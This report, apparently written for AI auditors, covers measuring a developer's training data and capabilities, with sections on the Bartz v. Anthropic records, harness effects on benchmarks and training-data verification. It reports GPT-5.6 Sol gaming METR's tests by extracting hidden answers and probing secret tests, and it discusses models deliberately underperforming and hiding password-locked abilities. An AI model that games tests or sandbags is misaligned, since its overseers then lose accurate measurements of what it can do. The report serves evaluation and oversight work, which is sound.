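Copying data leaves few traces that outsiders can see, so an auditor has to rely mostly on the developer's own records. Before reading them, the auditor must decide what to count, because developers train models on several different kinds of material.

| Kind of data | What it is | Sensible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled text | Pages that a program, called a crawler, copies from the web | Distinct tokens |
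| Licensed and purchased works | Books, news archives and similar material | Distinct tokens, with the number of works |
| User conversations | Chats with the developer's products | Distinct tokens, after deletions |
| Paid human work | Answers, ratings and corrections by hired people | Items, with hours worked |
| Training environments | Software in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, for reinforcement learning | Distinct tasks |
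| Model-generated text | Text that a model writes for use in training | Tokens, on a separate line |

Token counts don't measure training environments well. A programming task might take up a few thousand tokens, but a model can attempt it a million times and produce billions more. The developer generates those tokens with its own chips, so counting them as acquired data would count growth in compute twice. Text that models write for training raises the same problem, so it needs to be listed separately.

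The audit boundary for data could follow the rule for chips. A dataset would count as an addition from the day a copy reaches storage the developer controls, including storage an affiliate or contractor runs for it. The auditor can separately list licences that only let the developer search someone else's archive.

### One purchase, four growth rates

Suppose a developer has contracts with ten suppliers and holds 20 trillion tokens of text, which take up 80 terabytes and include 1 million books. It then signs an eleventh contract, for 2 million printed books, and scans them. Each book has about 100,000 tokens and takes up 50 megabytes, because the scans are stored as images of the pages.

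| Unit | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 80 terabytes | 180 terabytes | 125% |
| Tokens | 20 trillion | 20.2 trillion | 1% |
| Books | 1 million | 3 million | 200% |
| Contracts | 10 | 11 | 10% |

All four figures are true. Tokens are the best default for text because models train on them, while bytes depend heavily on the file format. But each developer divides text into tokens differently, and a new version of a developer's tokenizer might produce 10% fewer tokens from the same text. The auditor therefore has to count both stocks with the same version, for the same reason that chip-conversion ratios have to stay fixed.

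Even a consistent token count doesn't measure data quality. If a developer replaced a trillion tokens of well-edited books with a trillion tokens of forum posts, its count would stay the same. Anthropic's models got worse after it stopped training them on pirated books, according to internal records in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), and the company looked to buy books that were at least as good.

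### A data baseline, step by step

The auditor starts with a list of datasets. A few lines of an invented one might look like this:

| Dataset | Source and arrival | Legal basis | Distinct tokens | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl 14 | Own crawler, March–May | Claimed copyright exception | 9 trillion | Models A and B |
| News archive | Publisher, 2 June | Three-year licence | 50 billion | Model B |
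| Scanned books | Retailers, January–September | Purchase | 200 billion | None yet |
| Chats | Users who agreed, continuous | Terms of service | 400 billion | Model B |

The legal basis helps the auditor decide where to look for confirmation, such as the contract for a licence or the receipt for a purchase. It also shows when data must be removed. If the news licence ends after three years and the developer has to delete its copy, the stock falls, although Model B keeps whatever it learned from the data.

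Next, the developer calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that a standard program derives from the file's contents. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer then hashes the whole list of hashes and gives the result to the auditor at the cut-off date. That single string commits the developer to the contents of every listed file, even if there are hundreds of millions.

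The auditor doesn't need to hold the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying rules on AI training, describes a verifier that has only the data's hashes. When the verifier needs to run a check, the developer supplies the matching files to a computer cluster that can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage.

The third step is to remove duplicates. Identical files have identical fingerprints, but a PDF and a plain-text copy of the same book have different ones. To catch these, a program can extract the text, strip out the formatting, divide it into passages and hash each passage. Two files that share most of their passages are probably the same work. The auditor has to choose how much overlap makes two files duplicates. Requiring more overlap leaves a larger stock, so the threshold also has to stay the same at both dates.

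Finally, the developer keeps a training manifest, a record of which files went into which training run. The manifest links the data the developer holds to the models it has built. A developer can keep data for years without training on it, so the amount it holds and the amount it has trained on are separate quantities.

A fingerprint that the auditor received on 31 December proves that the file existed by then and that a matching file today is unchanged, but not that the list was complete. If a developer fingerprints only 900 of its 1,000 datasets, all 900 will pass every later check. A developer could also inflate its opening stock by listing worthless files, because a fingerprint of random noise looks like any other. The auditor can catch this by opening a random sample of the files, as with racks of chips.

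### When raw volume doubles

Suppose a developer holds 20 trillion tokens at the cut-off date, of which 12 trillion are distinct. Over the next year it collects another 20 trillion, mostly by crawling the web again:

| Part of the new material | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of files it already had | 9 trillion |
| Near-copies of files it already had | 5 trillion |
| Repeats within the new material | 2 trillion |
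| New text written by models | 1.5 trillion |
| Other new text | 2.5 trillion |

The raw volume has doubled from 20 to 40 trillion, but the distinct stock has grown by only a third, from 12 to 16 trillion. If the opening stock contained no model-generated text and the auditor excludes such text from the closing stock, growth is 21%.

The order of work also matters. An auditor who removed duplicates within the new material but didn't compare it with the old would count 18 trillion tokens as new. The stock would seem to have grown by 150%, from 12 to 30 trillion, which is further from the truth than the raw figure.

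### Finding out what arrived later

No single record covers every kind of acquisition, so the auditor has to combine several. Contracts and payments reveal licensed data, purchased books and hired workers, but free downloads leave no payment record. If the accounts show a payment to a publisher but the list of datasets includes nothing from that publisher, either the list is incomplete or the publisher hasn't delivered yet.

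Crawler logs show which sites the developer's crawler visited and when. Websites keep their own visitor logs, so the auditor can compare the developer's logs with those of a sample of sites, though sites won't recognise a crawler that hides its identity. Storage records cover data from any source. If the developer's storage grew by 100 terabytes and the listed additions account for 60, the auditor can ask what is in the other 40. Much of it may be saved models or ordinary business files, so a gap here is weaker evidence than a gap in a chip count.

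Training manifests give the most direct check. The auditor compares the fingerprint of every file in a run with the baseline and the recorded additions, and any file that matches neither is an unrecorded acquisition. The developer could also leave files out of the manifest, but the run's compute may reveal the omission. If a run used enough FLOP for 20 trillion tokens but its manifest lists only 15 trillion, the developer needs to explain the difference, which could have an innocent cause such as a second pass over some of the data.

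### What the records showed in Bartz v. Anthropic

A copyright case has produced an unusually detailed public account of how a frontier developer acquired data. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and their lawyers obtained internal messages, catalogues and testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) gives the sources and dates:

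| Date | Source | Copies of books |
|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3, a pirate collection | 196,640 |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | At least 5 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | At least 2 million |
| From 2024 | Printed books, bought and scanned | Millions |

Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books but paid nothing for the more than 7 million pirated copies it had acquired earlier. An auditor who worked only from payments would have missed the pirated copies. With a cut-off date at the end of 2023, the book collection would have seemed to that auditor to grow from almost nothing.

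Catalogues and staff messages filled that gap. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues for LibGen and PiLiMi that listed titles, authors and ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published books. According to the class certification order, PiLiMi offered 7 million copies, and Anthropic's engineers compared them with the 5 million they had from LibGen and took only the 2 million they lacked. An outsider who knew only the size of the PiLiMi collection would have overstated the number of copies added by a factor of 3.5.

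Even so, many duplicates remained. Neither side counted the overlap systematically, but an expert looked for 82 popular titles and found 65, 70 and 78 of them in the three collections. Any two collections must therefore have shared at least 53 of the titles (65 + 70 − 82). Across the three, Anthropic had 22 copies of six books by the authors who sued. Different editions and file formats may explain why the engineers' comparison missed so many duplicates.

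The catalogues also contained mistakes. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) quotes Anthropic's expert as saying that a public list of errors in LibGen had grown by about one post for every 400 books. At that rate, 7 million books would include some 17,500 with the wrong details. That matters for paying the right authors, but a 0.25% error would hardly affect a growth rate. Judge William Alsup left Books3 out of the class action because its thinner metadata and incomplete files made identifying titles and authors "too problematic," as quoted in MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025).

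The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of pirated copies. Duplicates explain part of the difference, and the rest arises because the settlement includes only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) explains that the lawyers reached a definite count by identifying each work by its copyright registration number. A data auditor needs a similar identifier that also covers unregistered and foreign books.

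The records showed much less about what Anthropic did with the books. It had trained different models on different subsets of the pirated and scanned collections. It gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then withdrew it in April 2025. It also said it couldn't count all the copies it had made, even those for training. Hundreds of engineers could copy books from the central library, and the library's own controls didn't limit them. Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic because it was asking for a ruling without a trial. An auditor could similarly treat any use that the developer can't document as unresolved.

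Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training models on the books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He ruled that replacing purchased printed books with scans was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had kept such copies even after deciding not to train on them. The ruling therefore depended on where each copy came from, whether Anthropic still held it, and how the company used it, all of which a data baseline would record.

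The public record doesn't settle whether Anthropic trained its released Claude models on pirated books. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot, but in the settlement Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. That is compatible with the court's account if the models the court described were never released. However, the statement doesn't mention Books3, and the case settled before a trial could test it. Training-data manifests for the released models would be the natural evidence.

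### Checking that the listed data produced the model

An auditor with a manifest still has to establish that it is true. A developer might train a model on undeclared data first and on the declared data afterwards, an evasion that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises in proposing a public trust for training data. The most detailed early answer comes from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their protocol, the developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verification has four main parts:

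1. The developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes to a random number it has chosen, and hashes the result. This gives a seed that determines both the model's random starting point and the order of the data. Changing one item changes both, which makes it extremely hard to invent a false dataset that would lead to the same model.
2. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. The measure is the model's average error on text kept out of training, minus its error on the training text. It should jump right after the model trains on that text.
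3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the model between checkpoints.
4. The verifier repeats the training between suspicious pairs of checkpoints and compares the results.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated four kinds of cheating:

| Cheating | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | The model changed abruptly at the join, and its memory of earlier data stopped there |
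| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | The memorisation test failed, even with 1% of the data |
| Adding 50% more similar text, or 5% of computer code, to one stretch of training | The memorisation test missed it, but the model changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the training confirmed the difference |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The memorisation test distinguished honest stretches from altered ones |

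The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when they sample 1% of the data, and repeating parts of the training takes more. If that share held for Llama 4 Scout, which took 5.0 million GPU-hours to train, the tests would take about 65,000 GPU-hours. But Scout trained on roughly 4,500 times as many tokens as the GPT-2 run, so the results may not carry over. The memorisation effect grew stronger in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training.

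The method's main weakness is that it can miss hidden additions to the training data. The verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about, and a modest amount added in a few stretches of training would escape all the checks. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations for this reason. It could still be useful for a growth audit, where a few secret books matter far less than a secret trillion tokens. A developer could also skip some declared data to make room for hidden data, so that the model changes by a normal amount, but the test for skipped data might catch this.

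The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on the complete dataset and the model produces some of that data, its attempts, during training. This is a serious gap for an auditor of current models. Later work hasn't closed the protocol's other gaps either. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial repeat of training.

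### Testing a finished model for a particular text

Without checkpoints, an auditor can try a membership test, which looks for signs that a particular text was in a model's training data. Most such tests measure how well the model predicts the text, because models predict familiar text better, though the difference is often tiny. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation peaked right after the model trained on a text and then faded. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Some apparent successes came from detecting differences in date, because the texts outside the training data were newer.

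An auditor can combine weak signals from many passages to test whether a model trained on a whole collection. Suppose a test flags 5% of passages that a model has never seen and 10% of those it trained on. The result for one passage means little, but among 1,000 passages from a publisher's archive, the auditor would expect about 50 flags if the archive was not in the training data and 100 if it was. If the passages are independent, chance would move the total by only about 7. But the 5% rate has to be measured on unseen text of the same kind and age. If the true rate for old, unseen articles is 10%, 100 flags would not be evidence that the model trained on the archive.

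Planted text avoids this difficulty. A publisher could write 1,000 versions of an invented sentence, put one of them online at random, and keep the rest secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published version would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the highest probability. A site that planted a new sentence every month could also help date a developer's crawl. A negative result would prove little, because a model may not retain a sentence that appeared only once in its training data.

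If a model can recite long passages of a book word for word, that is stronger evidence that the developer had the book, but it may not prove it, because famous passages appear all over the web. The auditor would also need access to the model without its usual filters. In Bartz, the court assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word, and noted that software around Claude kept such text from reaching users.

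Even a perfect membership test couldn't establish where a copy came from. Anthropic had both pirated and purchased copies of some of the same books, and the text would be the same in each. For a baseline, membership tests are most useful for catching a developer that falsely denies training on particular data. They can't measure how much data the developer holds, or detect data it holds but hasn't trained on.

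### What the EU and California require

Developers have to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires each provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies the format. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites.

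| | EU template | AB 2013 | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Broad bands for each type of content | Number of data points, with ranges allowed | Counts at the cut-off date, with and without duplicates |
| Sources | Main datasets and the most heavily crawled websites | Sources or owners of datasets | Every dataset, with its contract, receipt or log |
| Dates | Crawling period and latest collection date | Collection period and first use | Arrival date of each dataset |
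| Data held but not used | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fingerprints | None | None | One for each file |
| Updates | Every six months after further training, or sooner if the change is material | Before each new release or substantial modification | At every measurement date |

The EU's size bands are too wide to measure growth. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Llama 4 models, although Scout trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Maverick. AB 2013 lets developers choose their own ranges, and a "data point" can be a word, an image or a document, depending on the dataset.

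The duties to update are more useful. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a new summary should cover the additional training data, give the date of the update, and appear with the modified model. The Commission's form also asks for links to earlier versions, so an outsider can compare them. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that significantly modifies an existing model reports only the data it used for the modification. The auditor would have to combine that with the original developer's summary and remove any overlap.

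Neither law would have revealed the pirated books that Anthropic left unused, because both cover only data used to train a model. An auditor can still check the developer's private list of datasets against its public summaries. If a summary names a source that is missing from the list, the list is incomplete.

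## How are capabilities measured at the start and afterwards?

A model's test score depends on the test conditions as well as on the model itself, so a capability baseline has to record both. An invented record for 31 December might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Model A, released in October; Model B, finished on 12 December and not yet released; a hash of each model's parameters |
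| Tasks | 300 programming and research tasks, 200 of them secret |
| Harness | Version 4 of the auditor's standard software, and the developer's own |
| Elicitation | Three engineers spent ten days improving the prompts and tools |
| Spending | Up to 2 million tokens and $40 per attempt, with three attempts per task |
| Scoring | Average of the three attempts; exploiting a bug in the test counts as failure |

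A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

The list of models has to include unreleased ones. Suppose that at the start, released model A scores 40% and unreleased model B scores 55%, and a year later the developer's best model scores 70%. The gain is 15 percentage points if the baseline includes B and 30 if it doesn't. A model should probably be added to the list on the day it finishes training, because the developer can use it for research from then on.

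Keeping tasks secret protects against inflated scores from models that saw the answers in training. So ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't made public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Many models do better when they can use more computation to answer each question. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, which took less than a tenth of the computation of its original training. But o1 also writes out much more reasoning before it answers, so an auditor who allowed it only a few tokens per question would miss part of the gain.

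### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it needs fewer moves. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for the model with two harnesses on the same day. The figures below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, include the cost of each run.

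| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the model retains only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarize long conversations instead of losing the beginning.

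The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart, but they come from different effort settings. The harness alone changes the score by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort, so an auditor can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant.

On the Standard harness, the run at the max reasoning setting scored best and cost least, perhaps because a model that reasons well needs fewer moves. If the baseline had limited spending to $30,000, only that run would have stayed within the limit. The auditor should set the reasoning effort and the spending limit separately, and record tokens as well as dollars, because prices change.

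Mixing harnesses can greatly exaggerate growth. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW at first, compared this with the 99.9% that Astra scored with a different harness, which gives a gain of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

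### Rerunning the old model

An auditor can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running the old model with the new harness. Suppose the four scores are:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 90% |

The developer's score rose from 20% to 90%. The new model accounts for 30 of those 70 points if both models are tested with the old harness, and 45 if both are tested with the new one. The figures differ because the new model makes better use of the new harness. Neither is more correct, so the auditor should report both. The same method works for elicitation, by giving the old model the latest prompts and tools.

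OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI staff kept the reasoning and summarised the history, without changing the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

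The developer ran this test itself. The test also can't show how much of Astra's gain came from the model, because ARC Prize tested Astra on games that aren't public. To measure that, an auditor would need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games as Astra.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an even more extreme case. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives it 30.16%, but tested it at only one effort level because time was short. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, later reported 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is correct, most of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra's best score came from the software around the models.

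Reruns are possible only if the old model still exists, so the developer should agree at the cut-off date to keep a copy of each model's parameters. The auditor should keep a working copy of the harness. For a rerun, the auditor could use the hash in the baseline to confirm that the developer had supplied the right model.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. A growth audit seems to need both a fixed harness, which is better for measuring how much the models improved, and the best available harness, which is better for measuring what the developer can do on a given date. If a rule limits dangerous abilities, the second measurement matters more, because a model that does badly with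 software its developer never uses could still be dangerous with the software the developer does use.

### When the scoring rule decides the answer

METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's data, also measures models by their time horizon. It gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

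In June 2026, this method failed for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

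The last two columns below compare each result with GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the last column assumes that GPT-5's fell by the full 20%, to 171 minutes.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's horizon | 95% confidence interval | Growth since GPT-5 | Growth if GPT-5's horizon was 20% shorter |
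|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 3 times | 4 times |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 20 times | 25 times |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 75 times | Over 94 times |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Even with its usual rule, the interval for Sol alone is consistent with growth of 1.4 to 11 times. The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but at 71 hours Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

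None of the rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. Leaving it out removed all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative for a strong model. A better solution would be to fix the bugs and rerun the old and new models on the repaired tasks. METR thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so both should stay the same.

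METR could still assess risk, and judged that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It can be much easier to show that a model is below a distant threshold than to measure how fast models are improving. An auditor measuring growth couldn't rely on the long-term trend as METR did, because that trend is what the audit would be checking.

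The terms of METR's access also limit how much weight readers can put on its findings. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

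### How to put many benchmarks on one scale

Any single benchmark becomes uninformative once models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR's assessment of Anthropic relied, deals with this by combining dozens of benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. The basic equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

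where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and an a of 0.2. The equation then gives these expected scores:

| Capability | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
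| 140 | 27% | |
| 150 | 73% | 46 points |
| 160 | 95% | 22 points |
| 170 | 99% | 4 points |

Each step is a 10-point gain in capability, but the test score rises less and less as it approaches 100%. An auditor who looked only at this benchmark might conclude that progress had almost stopped. The auditor can avoid that mistake by using the index, as long as it also includes harder benchmarks.

The index can compare models even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, it can compare A with C through B. This helps when an auditor has incomplete records of older models, although the comparison is less certain when few benchmarks connect the models.

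The scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It would therefore be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, an auditor can compare rates of growth. If a developer gained 8 points a year before a certain date and 16 afterwards, its rate of progress doubled on this scale, and it would still have doubled if Epoch had chosen different numbers for the two models. That conclusion depends on the equation reasonably describing how scores rise with capability.

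The index can't correct for tests run under different conditions. If ARC-AGI-3 were the only benchmark, and with the same invented a of 0.2, Astra's score of 62.7% would put it 3 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99.9% would put it 35 points above. Including other benchmarks would reduce this effect, but if harnesses improved for every test at once, the gains would appear in the index as progress by the models.

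The index also reduces all abilities to one number. If a developer made its models much better at AI research and no better at anything else, the average could hide most of the change. The index is therefore better for measuring the general pace of progress than for deciding whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

Analysts using such measures can also disagree about whether capability growth has sped up. IFP, a think tank, noted that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both could have been right, since Anthropic might have sped up while the field as a whole had not. METR's lower estimate for all developers together is consistent with that.

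### Using an index to set limits

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using the Epoch index, or something like it, to manage a slowdown. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to serving outside customers, and another share, perhaps 25%, to published safety research. The government would measure the capabilities of their models, including internal ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Some of the benchmarks would be private so companies couldn't train for them.

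This use of the index can tolerate considerable error. Suppose the government wants a rise of 10 points a year and measures 16. Even if the measurement is off by 3 points, progress is too fast, and the government knows it should raise the minimum shares. If next year's figure is still too high, it can raise them again.

AI Futures Project also mentions a more direct rule, which would let companies use AI for their research only if the model scores below a set limit on the index. The same error causes more trouble under this rule. If the limit is 160 and the measurement could be off by 3 points, any model that scores between 157 and 163 is open to dispute, and a company's lawyers could challenge many choices of harness and scoring rule. The group's simpler alternative, a minimum age for models used in research, avoids that problem.

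The authors wrote these proposals in about a week and call them tentative. Nobody has tried to regulate a developer by its score on an index, and companies would probably shift their efforts towards skills that the index doesn't measure. AI Futures Project suggests concentrating on risky abilities such as automating AI research, which would give companies less room to do this.

### How much research does Claude lead?

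Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that they can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a first attempt at such a measurement, the R&D Automation Index.

The index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at this level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that draws on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

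Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

These shares don't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead halved the time needed for 90% of the work, research would be 1/(0.10 + 0.45) = 1.8 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller than either, because experiments also have to wait for chips.

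The result also depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose the index counted each task equally and Claude led 5 of 1,000 tasks in February. If staff then used Claude for 345 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude would lead 350 of 1,345 tasks, or 26%, without taking over any more of the original tasks. Weighting tasks by how long they would take a person would reduce this effect.

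Rating errors can also distort the results. If the rating model misclassified one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true AL4 share in August would be about 19%. The same model has to rate both months, because changing models could produce apparent growth by itself.

An outsider with access to the records could check much of this. The auditor would draw a random sample of tasks from February and August, remove the dates and any mention of particular models, and have people rate them. If their ratings agreed with the AI's at both dates, the growth would be credible. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which should be enough for this check. Until someone does it, the 26% is an unverified claim by Anthropic.

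### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

AI must cause a sustained doubling of the pace of progress to cross the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research staff.

Any such test has to establish both that progress has doubled and that AI is the reason. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that predates Anthropic's result, sets out one way to do this. It measures software progress, which includes the fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The warning sign is as much progress within 18 months as three years would bring at the 2020–2023 pace. If a developer used to halve the computation it needed every year,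 that would mean three halvings, or an eightfold reduction, within 18 months.

Using three years of progress makes it less likely that one lucky discovery will trigger the alarm, but the acceleration may then last 18 months before anyone confirms it. Forethought would accept one year of progress in six months if AI was very likely the cause. It wants developers to take measurements every two months.

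This test depends heavily on the baseline. If the developer had really been halving its needs every nine months, three halvings in 18 months would make it seem to have reached the threshold when it hadn't. An ordinary 18 months would include two halvings, so three would be an acceleration of only 1.5 times.

METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate can't show whether Anthropic's pace has doubled, because 2 is well inside the confidence interval. The estimate also covers later models than the ones Anthropic had assessed in July, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

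Finding the cause is harder, because progress could also speed up if a company hired more researchers or bought more chips. Forethought suggests surveys of staff and randomised trials. In a trial, the company would choose at random which tasks staff could use AI for, then compare how long the two groups of tasks took. That would give good evidence about individual tasks, but less about the pace of the whole company, since saving a day of programming doesn't help much if the next experiment has to wait a week for chips.

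Surveys are weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's February risk report, cites earlier METR research that found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. An outside auditor could check the pace of capability growth from internal models' test scores, but to check its cause, the auditor would probably need to help design the trials before they began.

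### Models that do worse than they could

All these measurements assume that models perform as well as they can. A model may underperform because its testers elicited its capabilities poorly, because its developer trained it to do badly, or because it recognises a test and holds back. METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, which would make it possible for Sol to hold back, but METR didn't report that it did.

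The effect on growth depends on which test was too low. Suppose a developer's true scores are 40% at the start and 60% at the end:

| Opening score | Closing score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 30%, too low | 60% | 30 points |
| 40% | 50%, too low | 10 points |
| 30%, too low | 50%, too low | 20 points |

Measured growth will be too high if the baseline score understates the models' capabilities, and too low if the closing score does. If both scores are too low by the same amount, the measured growth is correct, but the developer's models are more capable than the scores indicate. As with chips, a developer under a growth limit would want a high baseline and a low closing score. It could raise its baseline by training on the test questions, which is another reason to keep them secret.

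AI Futures Project says deliberate underperformance "seems likely to be detectable". Auditors could train a copy of the model on AI research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and use AI to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform. The group hasn't tested this, and experiments by others only partly support it.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples often fully recovered the ability without the password. Further training was less reliable when good examples weren't available, which could be a problem once models surpass the people who write the examples.

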